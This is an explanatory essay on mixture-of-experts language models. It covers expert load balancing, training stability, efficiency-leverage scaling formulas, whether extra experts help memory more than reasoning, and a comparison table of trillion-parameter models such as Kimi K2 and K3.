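Suppose a layer runs one of four experts per token, and one expert's gaps for eight tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a bias of zero, it gets no tokens. Its fair share is two, which any bias between 0.2 and 0.4 would give it. The fixed-step rule would take at least a hundred steps to reach that range, even with rival biases falling at the same time.

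Quantile Balancing doesn't hit the target exactly, because all the biases change at once and the program applies them to the next batch. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the loads settle within a few steps. Kimi says the method's main advantage is that it removes a sensitive setting.

The method needs information from the whole batch, which is spread over many machines. K3's software combines counts from all of them into a histogram and uses it to estimate the quantile. Neitemeier and colleagues at the German company Aleph Alpha found an efficient way to compute the exact value and compared it with another shortcut, which averages the quantiles from separate machines. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the exact version reduced the load on the busiest expert in the worst layer from 1.92 to 1.74 times its fair share. But within the small batches that individual machines process,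 the busiest expert still received more than six times its share. One bias per expert can't balance the load in every small batch, so K3's developers use a separate technique to even out the work across machines.

### Stability in very long training runs

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, and a severe one can force developers to return to an earlier copy of the model. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike, and they published the unsmoothed loss curve. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, also claims no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. For K3, Kimi claims only "stable and efficient training". All three are developers' statements about their own runs, which few outsiders could afford to repeat.

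The two spike-free runs are good evidence that developers can train very sparse models smoothly, but they give little reason to credit any particular balancing method. K2's developers credit a technique that limits attention scores. In an earlier run with a 53-billion-parameter model, these scores had quickly passed 1,000, a level that often leads to spikes or worse. Balancing the experts would not have removed this danger, because it came from attention.

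Experts collapsed in Trinity Large's early runs. Hernanz notes that the developers then made six changes at once, without testing which one helped. These included adding SMEBU and an extra balancing loss, and starting the model with six dense layers instead of three. The smaller Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini also finished training without spikes, after 10 trillion tokens each, using nearly the original fixed-step rule. So SMEBU was not necessary at their size, though it may be for 256 experts.

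Training has also diverged despite balancing methods. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers discovered the overloaded first layer while investigating a divergence that came after it, and they link the two. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, which used a balancing loss, experts collapsed layer by layer until training diverged. Problems often arise in the lowest sparse layers, and some developers avoid learned routing there. DeepSeek-V4, for example, assigns tokens to experts in its first three sparse layers by a fixed rule based on each token's identity.

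A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that all the experts are useful, either. Hernanz describes a model with about 60 billion parameters in which the routed experts in the lowest layers received so little gradient that their weights shrank. Eventually, switching them off barely changed the model, even though it still stored all their parameters.

### Does balance prevent specialization?

Text isn't evenly distributed among subjects, so a good division of labor might well be uneven. If a batch consists mostly of program code, an expert that is good at code should arguably get more than an equal share. Forcing equal loads would send some of that code to experts that are worse at it.

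How serious this is depends on the set of tokens over which the developer requires balance. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that training software usually computes the balancing loss within small batches. Suppose a model has two experts, and the router sends all code to one and all prose to the other. In a small batch of pure code, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 2, the highest possible value for two experts, so the penalty pushes the router to send some code to the prose expert. Over a large batch with equal amounts of code and prose, the same routing gives 1, and the penalty doesn't push the router to change it.

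Bias-based methods have the advantage of usually counting loads over the whole batch. They also apply the same correction to every token for a given expert. This changes only the score a token needs to be sent to that expert, so the tokens that score highest for it remain the most likely to get it. But a large enough bias can still override the router. In preliminary runs of Sigma-MoE-Tiny, which selects a single expert per token, biases in the lower layers grew until they determined the routing.

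Neitemeier and colleagues' experiments give a rough estimate of how much strict balance harms performance. They compared exact Quantile Balancing alone with four versions that also pushed for balance within small batches. After 100 billion training tokens, all four had 2% to 4% higher average prediction error on text from six benchmarks. After 500 billion tokens, however, one such version had slightly higher benchmark accuracy, 48.56% against 48.25%. With one run of each, a gap that small could easily be chance.

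## Total parameters, active parameters and what sparsity gains

A sparse model sends each token through only a few of its experts, so its size can be counted in two ways. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores. Its active parameters are those in the selected experts and in the parts that every token passes through, such as attention, the routers and any shared experts.

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, approximate both counts for a common design, leaving out the vocabulary tables:

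total ≈ ld²(4 + 3n/g)

active ≈ ld²(4 + 3k/g)

Here l is the number of layers, d the model's width, n the number of experts in each layer and k the number that run for each token. Granularity, g, is the model's width divided by an expert's inner width. The 4 is the number of weight matrices in attention, and the 3 is the number in each expert. One of their models has 18 layers, a width of 1,024 and a granularity of 4, and it runs 8 of 128 experts. The brackets come to 100 and 10, so the model stores about 1.9 billion parameters and uses about 190 million per token. Doubling the number of experts to 256 raises the first bracket to 196 and leaves the second at 10.

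This model has 16 times as many experts as it runs for each token, but only 10 times as many parameters as it uses, because attention runs for every token. "Sparsity" can refer to either ratio. Another common measure, the activation ratio, is the share of a layer's experts, routed and shared, that run for a token. Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, runs 8 of 384 routed experts and one shared expert, so its activation ratio is 9/385, or 2.3%. Its report, *Kimi K2*, gives the sparsity as 384/8 = 48. The model's ratio of total to active parameters is 32 (1.04 trillion to 32.6 billion).

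Nearly all of K2's parameters are in its routed experts. The 60 sparse layers contain 23,040 of these experts, each with about 44 million parameters, for a total of about 1.01 trillion. Each token uses 480 experts, which together have about 21 billion parameters.

By the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per active parameter, K2 needs about 65 billion FLOP to process a token, not counting attention's comparisons between tokens. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes those comparisons for texts of 8,192 tokens. The designs it tests needed between 7 and 17 FLOP of training compute per active parameter per token, compared with 6 in the usual rule. The paper therefore treats compute per token, active parameters and total parameters as three separate quantities. Three of its designs needed nearly the same compute per token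 but had from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters.

### The training compute of Kimi K2

K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

again without the comparisons in attention. A dense model with 1.04 trillion parameters would take about 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, or 32 times as much.

The 32-fold figure overstates the saving, because the dense model would apply all its trillion parameters to every token and would very probably be better. Liew and colleagues' fitted formula implies that halving the number of active experts raises the loss by about 1.3% when total parameters and training tokens stay the same.

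A dense model with 32.6 billion parameters would be an equally poor comparison, because it would take about as much compute to train as K2 and would almost certainly be worse. The dense model that matches K2's loss must be between these two in size, and the compute needed to train it determines how much sparsity saves.

### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, call this saving efficiency leverage:

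efficiency leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute the sparse model needs, at the same loss

A leverage of 2 means the sparse model reaches the dense model's loss with half the compute. The definition compares each kind of model at its best, so a badly tuned dense model would make sparsity look more valuable than it is.

To avoid this, the team at the Chinese company Ant Group first found good settings for both kinds of model. Sparse models did best with larger batches, probably because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. They also needed a different split of compute between model size and training text. According to the team's formulas, the best sparse model at 10²² FLOP uses 44% less compute per token than the best dense model and is trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

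The team trained more than 300 models, with up to 28 billion total parameters. In the main experiment, they fixed the number and size of the active experts and varied the total number from 2 to 256, with training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. More experts gave a lower loss at every budget, down to the lowest activation ratio they tried, 0.8%.

They then fitted a formula to the leverage. With logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, which reproduce the team's own prediction, it is:

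leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²)

A is the activation ratio, C the training compute in FLOP and G the granularity, which Tian and colleagues define as twice the model's width divided by an expert's inner width. (The full version has one more constant, with a fitted value so large that it makes no difference.) The parts work as follows:

- **A + 0.0163** is the base of the power. The exponent is negative at the budgets they studied, so a smaller base means more leverage. When A is 1, the model is dense, and the leverage is very close to 1, as it should be.
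- **0.0163** limits the benefit of idle experts. Even with an unlimited number of them, the base can't fall below this value. At 10²² FLOP and a granularity of 12, the leverage can't go above about 14.
- **−0.0761 log C** makes the exponent more negative as compute grows, so leverage rises with the budget.
- **The two terms in log G** produce a curve with a best point at a granularity of about 11. Finer or coarser experts give less leverage.

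For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOP, the base is 0.0473 and the exponent −0.65, which gives a leverage of 7.2. With a granularity of 2, it would be 5.3. The same calculation for other activation ratios and budgets, again with a granularity of 12, gives:

| Activation ratio | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
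| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

Only the 10²⁰ column lies within the budgets of the main experiments.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with one larger pair of models. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used a little over seven times as much compute. If the formula was right, the two should have ended with about the same loss.

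The sparse and dense models reached the same loss to within about 0.01. According to the paper's introduction, the sparse model had the lower loss, but according to the detailed results it only managed to "nearly match" the dense one. This discrepancy hardly matters for the estimate, because at a loss of around 2, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 7% in a dense model's size under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law.

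The sparse model averaged 45.5% on 34 benchmarks, and the dense one averaged 44.0%. The lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1 without HumanEval-Plus, a programming test on which the sparse model scored 51.8% and the dense one 35.4%. The sparse model's score on that test is strange, because HumanEval-Plus uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, yet the model scored only 35.4% on HumanEval. The dense model was 12 points better on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Overall, the benchmarks support the conclusion that the models were about equally good.

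This is good evidence for a sevenfold reduction in training compute at a modest scale, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and counts only arithmetic operations. The sparse model also needs nearly three times as much memory to store its parameters.

The formula gives a leverage of about 15 for K2's activation ratio, granularity and training compute. A dense model trained on the same text would then need nearly 500 billion parameters to match K2. But K2 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as the largest run in the main experiments, so this estimate is little more than a guess. If it is roughly right, the gain from sparsity was about half what K2's 32-fold ratio of total to active parameters suggests.

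### Adding experts to a sparse model

Before training K2, its developers ran smaller experiments to choose the number of experts. They kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active and varied the total, so that sparsity (total routed experts divided by active ones) ranged from 8 to 64. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32.

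These factors compare sparse models with one another, so they aren't efficiency leverage. They still provide an outside check on Tian and colleagues' formula, because a different company obtained them with a different optimizer. For a budget of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and K2's granularity, the formula predicts factors of about 2.1, 1.5 and 1.15. These predictions agree well with the factors for the sparser models, but the formula seems to overestimate the gain from a sparsity of 8. The comparison is rough because the small models may not have had K2's granularity.

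Returns diminish in both sets of results. Raising sparsity from 8 to 16 saves more compute than raising it from 16 to 32, although each step doubles the number of experts. K2's developers chose 48 even though 64 performed better, because more experts would have made the system harder to run.

Researchers have not found the point where adding experts stops helping. Google's ST-MoE team reported in 2022 that gains shrank sharply beyond 256 experts. In 2026, Li and colleagues still found improvements when the experts in a layer held 128 times as many parameters as the layer used for each token. Their models had between 10 million and 300 million active parameters. At the two smallest sizes, 10 and 20 million, sparse models did worse than dense ones in every configuration. But when they were trained on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively, the results resembled those at 50 million, where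 sparse models usually did better. The smallest models had apparently received too little training for their experts to become useful.

### When memory is the limit

A developer with a fixed amount of memory can add experts only by making something else smaller, such as the model's width, its depth or the experts themselves.

Liew and colleagues, at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, studied this problem with models of 30 million to 3 billion total parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss (on a logarithmic scale), and active parameters alone explained 64%. Their preferred formula has three terms:

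loss ∝ N^−0.052 × n^0.023 × k^−0.018

N is the total number of parameters, n the number of experts in a layer and k the number that run. Doubling N by making the model wider or deeper, with the same n and k, lowers the loss by about 3.5%. Doubling k within the same memory lowers it by about 1.2%. Doubling n within the same memory raises it by about 1.6%, because the rest of the model has to shrink to make room.

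The last result is compatible with the finding that more experts always help, because if the developer has memory to spare, doubling the number of experts nearly doubles N as well. Together, these changes multiply the loss by 2^(0.023 − 0.052), lowering it by about 2%. Liew and colleagues conclude that developers should make the model as large as memory allows, run as many experts per token as the computing budget allows, and use no more experts than necessary. In a direct test, 8 active experts out of 128 did better than 16 out of 256 at the same total size.

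Their figures somewhat overstate the importance of total parameters. With the training text fixed, a larger model usually took more compute to train, which accounted for part of its advantage. The researchers also acknowledge that the models were small.

A sparse model can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters when both get the same training compute. If each stores 8 billion parameters but the sparse model uses only 2 billion per token, it can process four times as much text, which may more than make up for using fewer parameters per token. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted one scaling law to both dense and sparse models. Tian and colleagues summarize the result as showing that sparse models can do better than dense ones even with the same memory or the same total number of parameters. Sparse models therefore don't always need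 more memory to save compute, though some do, such as Ling-mini-beta compared with its dense rival.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar and colleagues studied how to optimize sparsity together with model size and training compute. They found that larger, sparser models did better when compute was fixed and memory was unlimited, and Tian and colleagues later found the same. Abnar and colleagues also found that a lower pretraining loss did not always lead to the same benchmark results for sparse and dense models.

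Wan and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, searched over all three quantities at once. They trained more than 670 sparse models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. As the budget rose, a wider range of designs came close to the best loss. If this continues at larger scales, a developer can choose a design that suits the available chips and still come close to the best loss.

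### Does the gain grow with compute?

Early evidence suggested that sparse models would lose their advantage as models grew. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues varied model size and the number of experts while training on a fixed dataset, and concluded that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain scale.

The fixed dataset now looks like the main reason for that conclusion. A larger model needs more text to train well, and Tian and colleagues found that a sparse model should get more text than a dense one for the same compute. With the amount of text fixed, the large sparse models in the 2022 experiments were probably undertrained. Li and colleagues' results for very small models fit this explanation, since their sparse models caught up when they had more text.

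*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts, and found that sparse models consistently beat dense ones, with more than tenfold savings in some cases. Tian and colleagues agree that the advantage grows with compute, but they usually measured less than a tenfold saving. They suggest two reasons for the difference. The 2024 models ran a smaller share of their experts, 1 in 64 rather than 1 in 32, which increases the saving. The 2024 experiments also used the same training settings throughout, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

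Clark and colleagues' work is still relevant because Tian and colleagues took from it the part of their own formula that limits the benefit of idle experts.

The newer studies provide fairly strong evidence that leverage grows with compute over the budgets they tested. In Tian and colleagues' formula, at an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, leverage rises by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute. It is much less certain whether the rise continues up to the scale of K2. The recommended amount of training text also depends on the formula used. Extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula for sparse models gives about 9.6 trillion tokens, and Wan and colleagues' gives about 5.9 trillion. The forecast also assumes that developers can find enough new text, which matters because repeated text harms the performance of sparse models more than that of dense ones.

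### How small should the experts be?

The studies also disagree about the best size for an expert, partly because they define granularity in different ways. Converting their results to an expert's inner width, as a multiple of the model's width, makes them easier to compare:

| Study | Definition of granularity | Best granularity | Expert's inner width / model's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 4 × model width / expert width | finer is always better | no best value found |
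| Tian and colleagues | 2 × model width / expert width | 8 to 12 | 1/6 to 1/4 |
| Liew and colleagues | model width / expert width | 4 to 8 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Li and colleagues, 50 million active parameters | expert width / dense layer's inner width | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 to 2 |
| Li and colleagues, 300 million active parameters | expert width / dense layer's inner width | 1/8 or less | 1/2 or less |

(The conversion for Li and colleagues assumes that a dense layer's inner width is four times the model's width, which is the usual proportion.)

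Krajewski and colleagues may disagree less with the later studies than it appears. A granularity of 16 means an expert a quarter as wide as the model by Krajewski's definition, but an eighth as wide by Tian's. Tian and colleagues therefore tested smaller experts, and Krajewski's 2024 experiments may have ended before the loss began to rise again. K2's experts have an inner width of 2,048 in a model 7,168 wide, a ratio of about 0.29, which is slightly larger than either Tian's or Liew's results suggest is best.

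The studies are harder to reconcile on how the best expert size changes as models grow. Li and colleagues found that larger models did better with relatively smaller experts, while Tian and colleagues found about the same best granularity at every budget. Liew and colleagues tested two model sizes and, in contrast to Li and colleagues, found that the larger model did better with coarser experts, though the difference was only 0.3%.

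Differences in routing may explain some of this. Tian and colleagues found that larger experts did better when the router used experts unevenly, so researchers who used a weaker balancing method could recommend larger experts.

Studies also disagree about shared experts. Li and colleagues found no benefit from them, but Tian and colleagues got their best results with a small number. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, having none usually raised the loss, and for budgets above 10²⁰ FLOP the best share was about 8% of the active experts. In practice, they recommend a single shared expert. Both teams agree that the number of shared experts matters much less than the total number of experts.

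### The 2.5-fold claim for Kimi K3

K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi team claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. This number isn't comparable with efficiency leverage, because K2 is already a sparse model. It also doesn't mean that K3 takes less compute to run, since K3 uses about 3.2 times as many parameters for each token as K2.

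Kimi's announcement attributes the gain to a new form of attention, new connections between layers, greater sparsity and better "training and data recipes", but doesn't give each one's share of the 2.5. Raschka, an independent researcher who reviewed the design, notes that the new connections between layers slightly improve the loss and add about 4% to training cost. K3 also has experts that work on compressed representations and was trained with a modified optimizer.

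Greater sparsity probably accounts for little of the improvement. K3 runs 16 of 896 routed experts, which raises the ratio of total to active routed experts from 48 in K2 to 56. In the K2 experiments, the larger step from 32 to 48 reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.15. Measured in parameters, K3 is less sparse than K2, with a ratio of total to active parameters of 27, compared with 32 for K2.

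## What extra experts do not improve

A language model needs enough capacity to store facts and enough computation per token to use them. Extra experts add capacity but not computation per token, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token and the token still passes through the same number of layers.

Greater sparsity lowers the achievable pretraining loss at every compute budget, as *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found, but you can't tell from the loss alone which capabilities improved. A model that has memorized more names and dates gets a lower loss even if it is no better at finding a bug in a program.

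### Storage and computation per token

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage directly by training models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. The attributes were mostly random, so a model could know them only by storing them. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A sparse model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than the dense models, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. It therefore stored nearly nine times as much as a dense model with the same number of active parameters would.

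Looped models provide the opposite test because they add computation without adding parameters, by sending each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped and ordinary models of the same size both store about 2 bits per parameter. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), looping lowered the prediction error on mathematics but did little for commonsense tasks that need stored knowledge. Those models had only about 200 million parameters.

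The two resources aren't completely separate, though. Different experts can perform different calculations, so with more experts to choose from, a token may get a more suitable one for the same amount of arithmetic. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves a version of this for smooth functions. It shows that the error can fall with more active parameters or with more experts, depending on which is the bottleneck. The proof assumes an idealized router and gives worst-case bounds, so it can't be used to predict how much a real model gains.

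### Graphs, phone books and benchmarks

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that adding experts does not solve. The model receives a list of the connections in a network of points and has to determine whether a two-step route links a given start to a given end. The paper proves that a one-layer sparse model needs a width that grows almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts it has. Attention has to compress everything relevant into one list of numbers, which is all the experts receive. If that list is too short, necessary information is lost before any expert runs. A dense model as wide as the number of points can solve the problem.

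The theorem is limited as evidence against sparse models. The bottleneck is in attention, so a dense feed-forward layer of any size would fail at the same width. The proof also covers only a single layer that answers immediately, whereas real models have many layers and can write down intermediate results.

Jelassi and colleagues proved nearly the reverse for memorization. To learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs, a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n, because a smaller one can't represent all the possible sets of labels. A sparse model of width m can divide the inputs among K experts, so it needs about n/K + Km active parameters. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, that is 20,000, compared with about a million for the dense model (leaving out constants and logarithmic factors).

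They then trained small models on two artificial tasks:

- **Phone books.** The models memorized between 100,000 and 3 million invented names, each with an eight-digit number. Capacity was the largest book from which a model could recall at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total number of parameters, even when they ran only 2 of 64 experts. One with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size.
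- **Shortest paths.** The models trained on a million graphs and then had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy mostly followed the number of active parameters.

Models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics showed the same pattern. With equal total parameters, sparse models roughly matched dense ones on world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

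That comparison puts sparse models at a disadvantage because the dense model does far more computation per token. Jelassi and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models with equal prediction error on held-out text. The sparse models did better on factual knowledge and about as well on reasoning, usually with fewer active parameters. Their experiments support the claim that experts improve memory more than reasoning, but not the stronger claim that experts leave reasoning unchanged.

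### When more experts lower math scores

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can make a model worse at mathematics. They trained 16-layer models with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and 2 to 16 experts active per token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. They tested recall with trivia questions from TriviaQA and reasoning with school-level word problems from GSM8K.

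With width and the number of active experts held constant, adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss. TriviaQA scores also rose, but GSM8K scores rose at first and then fell. Sparser models did better on GSM8K when few parameters were active, while denser models did better when many were active.

Nakamura and colleagues give two explanations. One is that reasoning needs computation per token. In support, they found that among models with the same pretraining loss, those that ran more experts scored higher on GSM8K, while TriviaQA scores depended almost entirely on the loss. (This conflicts somewhat with Jelassi and colleagues' comparison at equal prediction error, perhaps because Nakamura and colleagues included larger and sparser models.)

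The other explanation is a shortage of training text. Each additional expert leaves fewer tokens for the rest. GSM8K scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and a model trained on 125 billion tokens reaches that ratio at about 6 billion total parameters.

I find the shortage of text the better explanation for the fall itself.

Adding experts doesn't reduce the computation per token, so a lack of computation could explain why scores stop rising but not why they drop. The shift toward denser models at larger sizes may have the same cause as the drop, since all the models trained on the same amount of text and the larger ones had less per parameter.

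The shortage of training text was severe in the sparsest large models. One with a width of 2,048 and 128 experts per layer has about 52 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 15 for Kimi K2 and about 43 for Trinity Large. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the best design for reasoning might be sparser with more training text.

A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same reversal on two programming tests. This result is more relevant to self-improving code, but it is harder to interpret because training went through the Python text four times.

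### Repeated text

In September 2026 experiments by Jha and colleagues, repetition began to hurt the performance of sparse models at four passes over the training text. Sparse models still beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters at up to 16 passes, but did worse at 32. At high repetition, the loss on the training text fell toward zero, a clear sign of memorization.

The damage from repetition depended mainly on total parameters. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it affected sparse models with 158 million and 244 million in total, even though the sparse models used only 80 million per token. The extra parameters that help a sparse model recall facts also make it easier for the model to memorize its training text.

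Jha and colleagues propose that early routing decisions make this worse, since each expert keeps receiving the same small share of the text. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens in one set of models already kept the same top expert from one check to the next, and over 95% did by the end.

To measure how much the model depended on each expert, the researchers switched experts off one at a time and recorded the rise in loss. Training for 32 passes instead of one made the typical rise 1.1 times as large in models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. Dropout reduced both this dependence and the overfitting. The routing stayed largely fixed, which suggests that the main problem is what the experts learn from their share of the text.

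Developers who want to train larger sparse models may soon run short of new text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection of filtered web text, keeps 2.4% of a 280-trillion-token crawl, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would be a little over two passes through a collection that size. If a developer had ten times K2's training compute and increased model size and text by the same factor, the run would need about 49 trillion tokens, or about seven passes.

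That calculation is pessimistic, because developers also have books, code and other sources, and they can filter less strictly. In one of Jha and colleagues' comparisons, a single pass through unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes through the filtered version. Mixing in fresh web text reduced the damage from repeating academic papers, but it did not help with repeated code. Dropout and similar methods limited the overfitting but did not fully replace fresh text. All these models had at most 8.5 billion total parameters, so it remains uncertain how many passes a trillion-parameter model can tolerate.

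### Long chains of reasoning

Current models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each token requires another run through the model, and each run can use the results of earlier ones. Kimi K2 uses about 65 billion FLOP per token. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning therefore uses about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, with no change to the model's parameters.

Research on looped models makes it plausible that this extra computation helps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that looped models with few parameters could match ordinary models on reasoning problems when both did the same amount of computation. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the 2025 paper also found that a looped model can reproduce m steps of written reasoning with m loops.

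Nakamura and colleagues tested another form of extra computation at the time of use, in which their models wrote 128 separate solutions to each GSM8K problem, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and gave the most common answer. Scores rose, but the sparsest models still scored lower than less sparse ones. With still more solutions, this drop shrank in models that ran 8 experts per token and grew in those that ran 2. Running more experts than the model had used in training didn't help in the end.

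Voting among separate solutions isn't a substitute for a long chain, because no solution can build on another. The experiment therefore does little to weaken the case for long chains. A sparse model can largely make up for its low compute per token by writing a long chain. A dense model can write one too, and a fair comparison has to count the compute for the whole answer. Long chains help less with undertrained experts, since every step still depends on what those experts learned.

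### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on whether its solutions work, so it might correct a tendency to memorize. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. All their models improved, but those with too many experts still did worse than the others.

This is weak evidence about current models, because the training lasted only 105 steps and limited each solution to 1,024 tokens. The pattern also held only partly when the researchers removed GSM8K problems and close imitations from the pretraining text. The decline before reinforcement learning remained, but the results after reinforcement learning changed, and the researchers left that change for later work.

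Reinforcement learning may teach a model new skills or only make it use existing ones more reliably. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model initially produced the desired output about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not work, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Reinforcement learning can therefore add a great deal when the feedback is detailed enough, though this experiment didn't compare sparse and dense models.

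Sparse models are also harder to train. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares a dense 14-billion-parameter model with a sparse one that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It rates the sparse model's potential higher, but warns that its routing can collapse and that standard GRPO doesn't work on it without changes. Reinforcement learning may well reduce sparse models' disadvantage in reasoning, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

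### Very sparse models that reason well

Many leading open models are very sparse. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, list recent ones with roughly 750 billion to 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 32 to 104 billion are active. They also report GSM8K scores for three sparse models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | GSM8K |
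|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 89.5% |

These scores show that very sparse models can do this kind of mathematics. The smallest model beats one with more than five times as many active parameters, so training methods and data matter a lot. But the table doesn't show that the extra experts helped with reasoning, because it has no dense models trained on the same text with the same compute. Developers may also choose sparse designs because they save compute, even if a dense model of the same total size would reason better.

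From Kimi K2 to K3, Moonshot AI increased active parameters by a larger factor than total parameters, which is consistent with a need for more computation per token.

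## What a trillion parameters means in practice

Google published a model with more than a trillion parameters in January 2021, four years before that size became common among leading open models. The table below lists the main examples, along with Google's earlier 600-billion-parameter model, GShard.

Most of the recent figures come from the developers' own documents: *Kimi K2*, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) for Ant Group's Ling-1T, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Kimi's model card for K3. The figures for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro come from akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*, which repeats the developer's model card. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 come from secondary reports and are less certain.

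| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer (used per token) | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | – | 2,048 (up to 2) | Google |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | – | 2,048 (1) | Google |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | – | – | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | 64 (2) | Google |
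| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 (8) | Moonshot AI |
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1 trillion | about 50 billion | 256 (8) | Ant Group |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 384 (8) | Xiaomi, through akmaier |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 (paper) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 (6) | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 (16) | Moonshot AI |
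| Qwen3.8 | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | – | secondary reports |

(A dash means that there is no reliable figure.)

Switch-C had as many parameters in 2021 as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has in 2026, so a high parameter count was not enough to make a model capable.

### Why the models of 2021 did not lead

GShard could only translate, from 100 languages into English. Switch-C was a general language model, but it scored lower on the reading test SQuAD than Switch-XXL, a model from the same team with a quarter of the parameters. Switch-C gave exactly the right answer 87.7% of the time and Switch-XXL 89.6%, though Switch-XXL did about ten times as much computation per token. The Beijing Academy claimed strong results for Wu Dao 2.0 but published too little for outsiders to check them.

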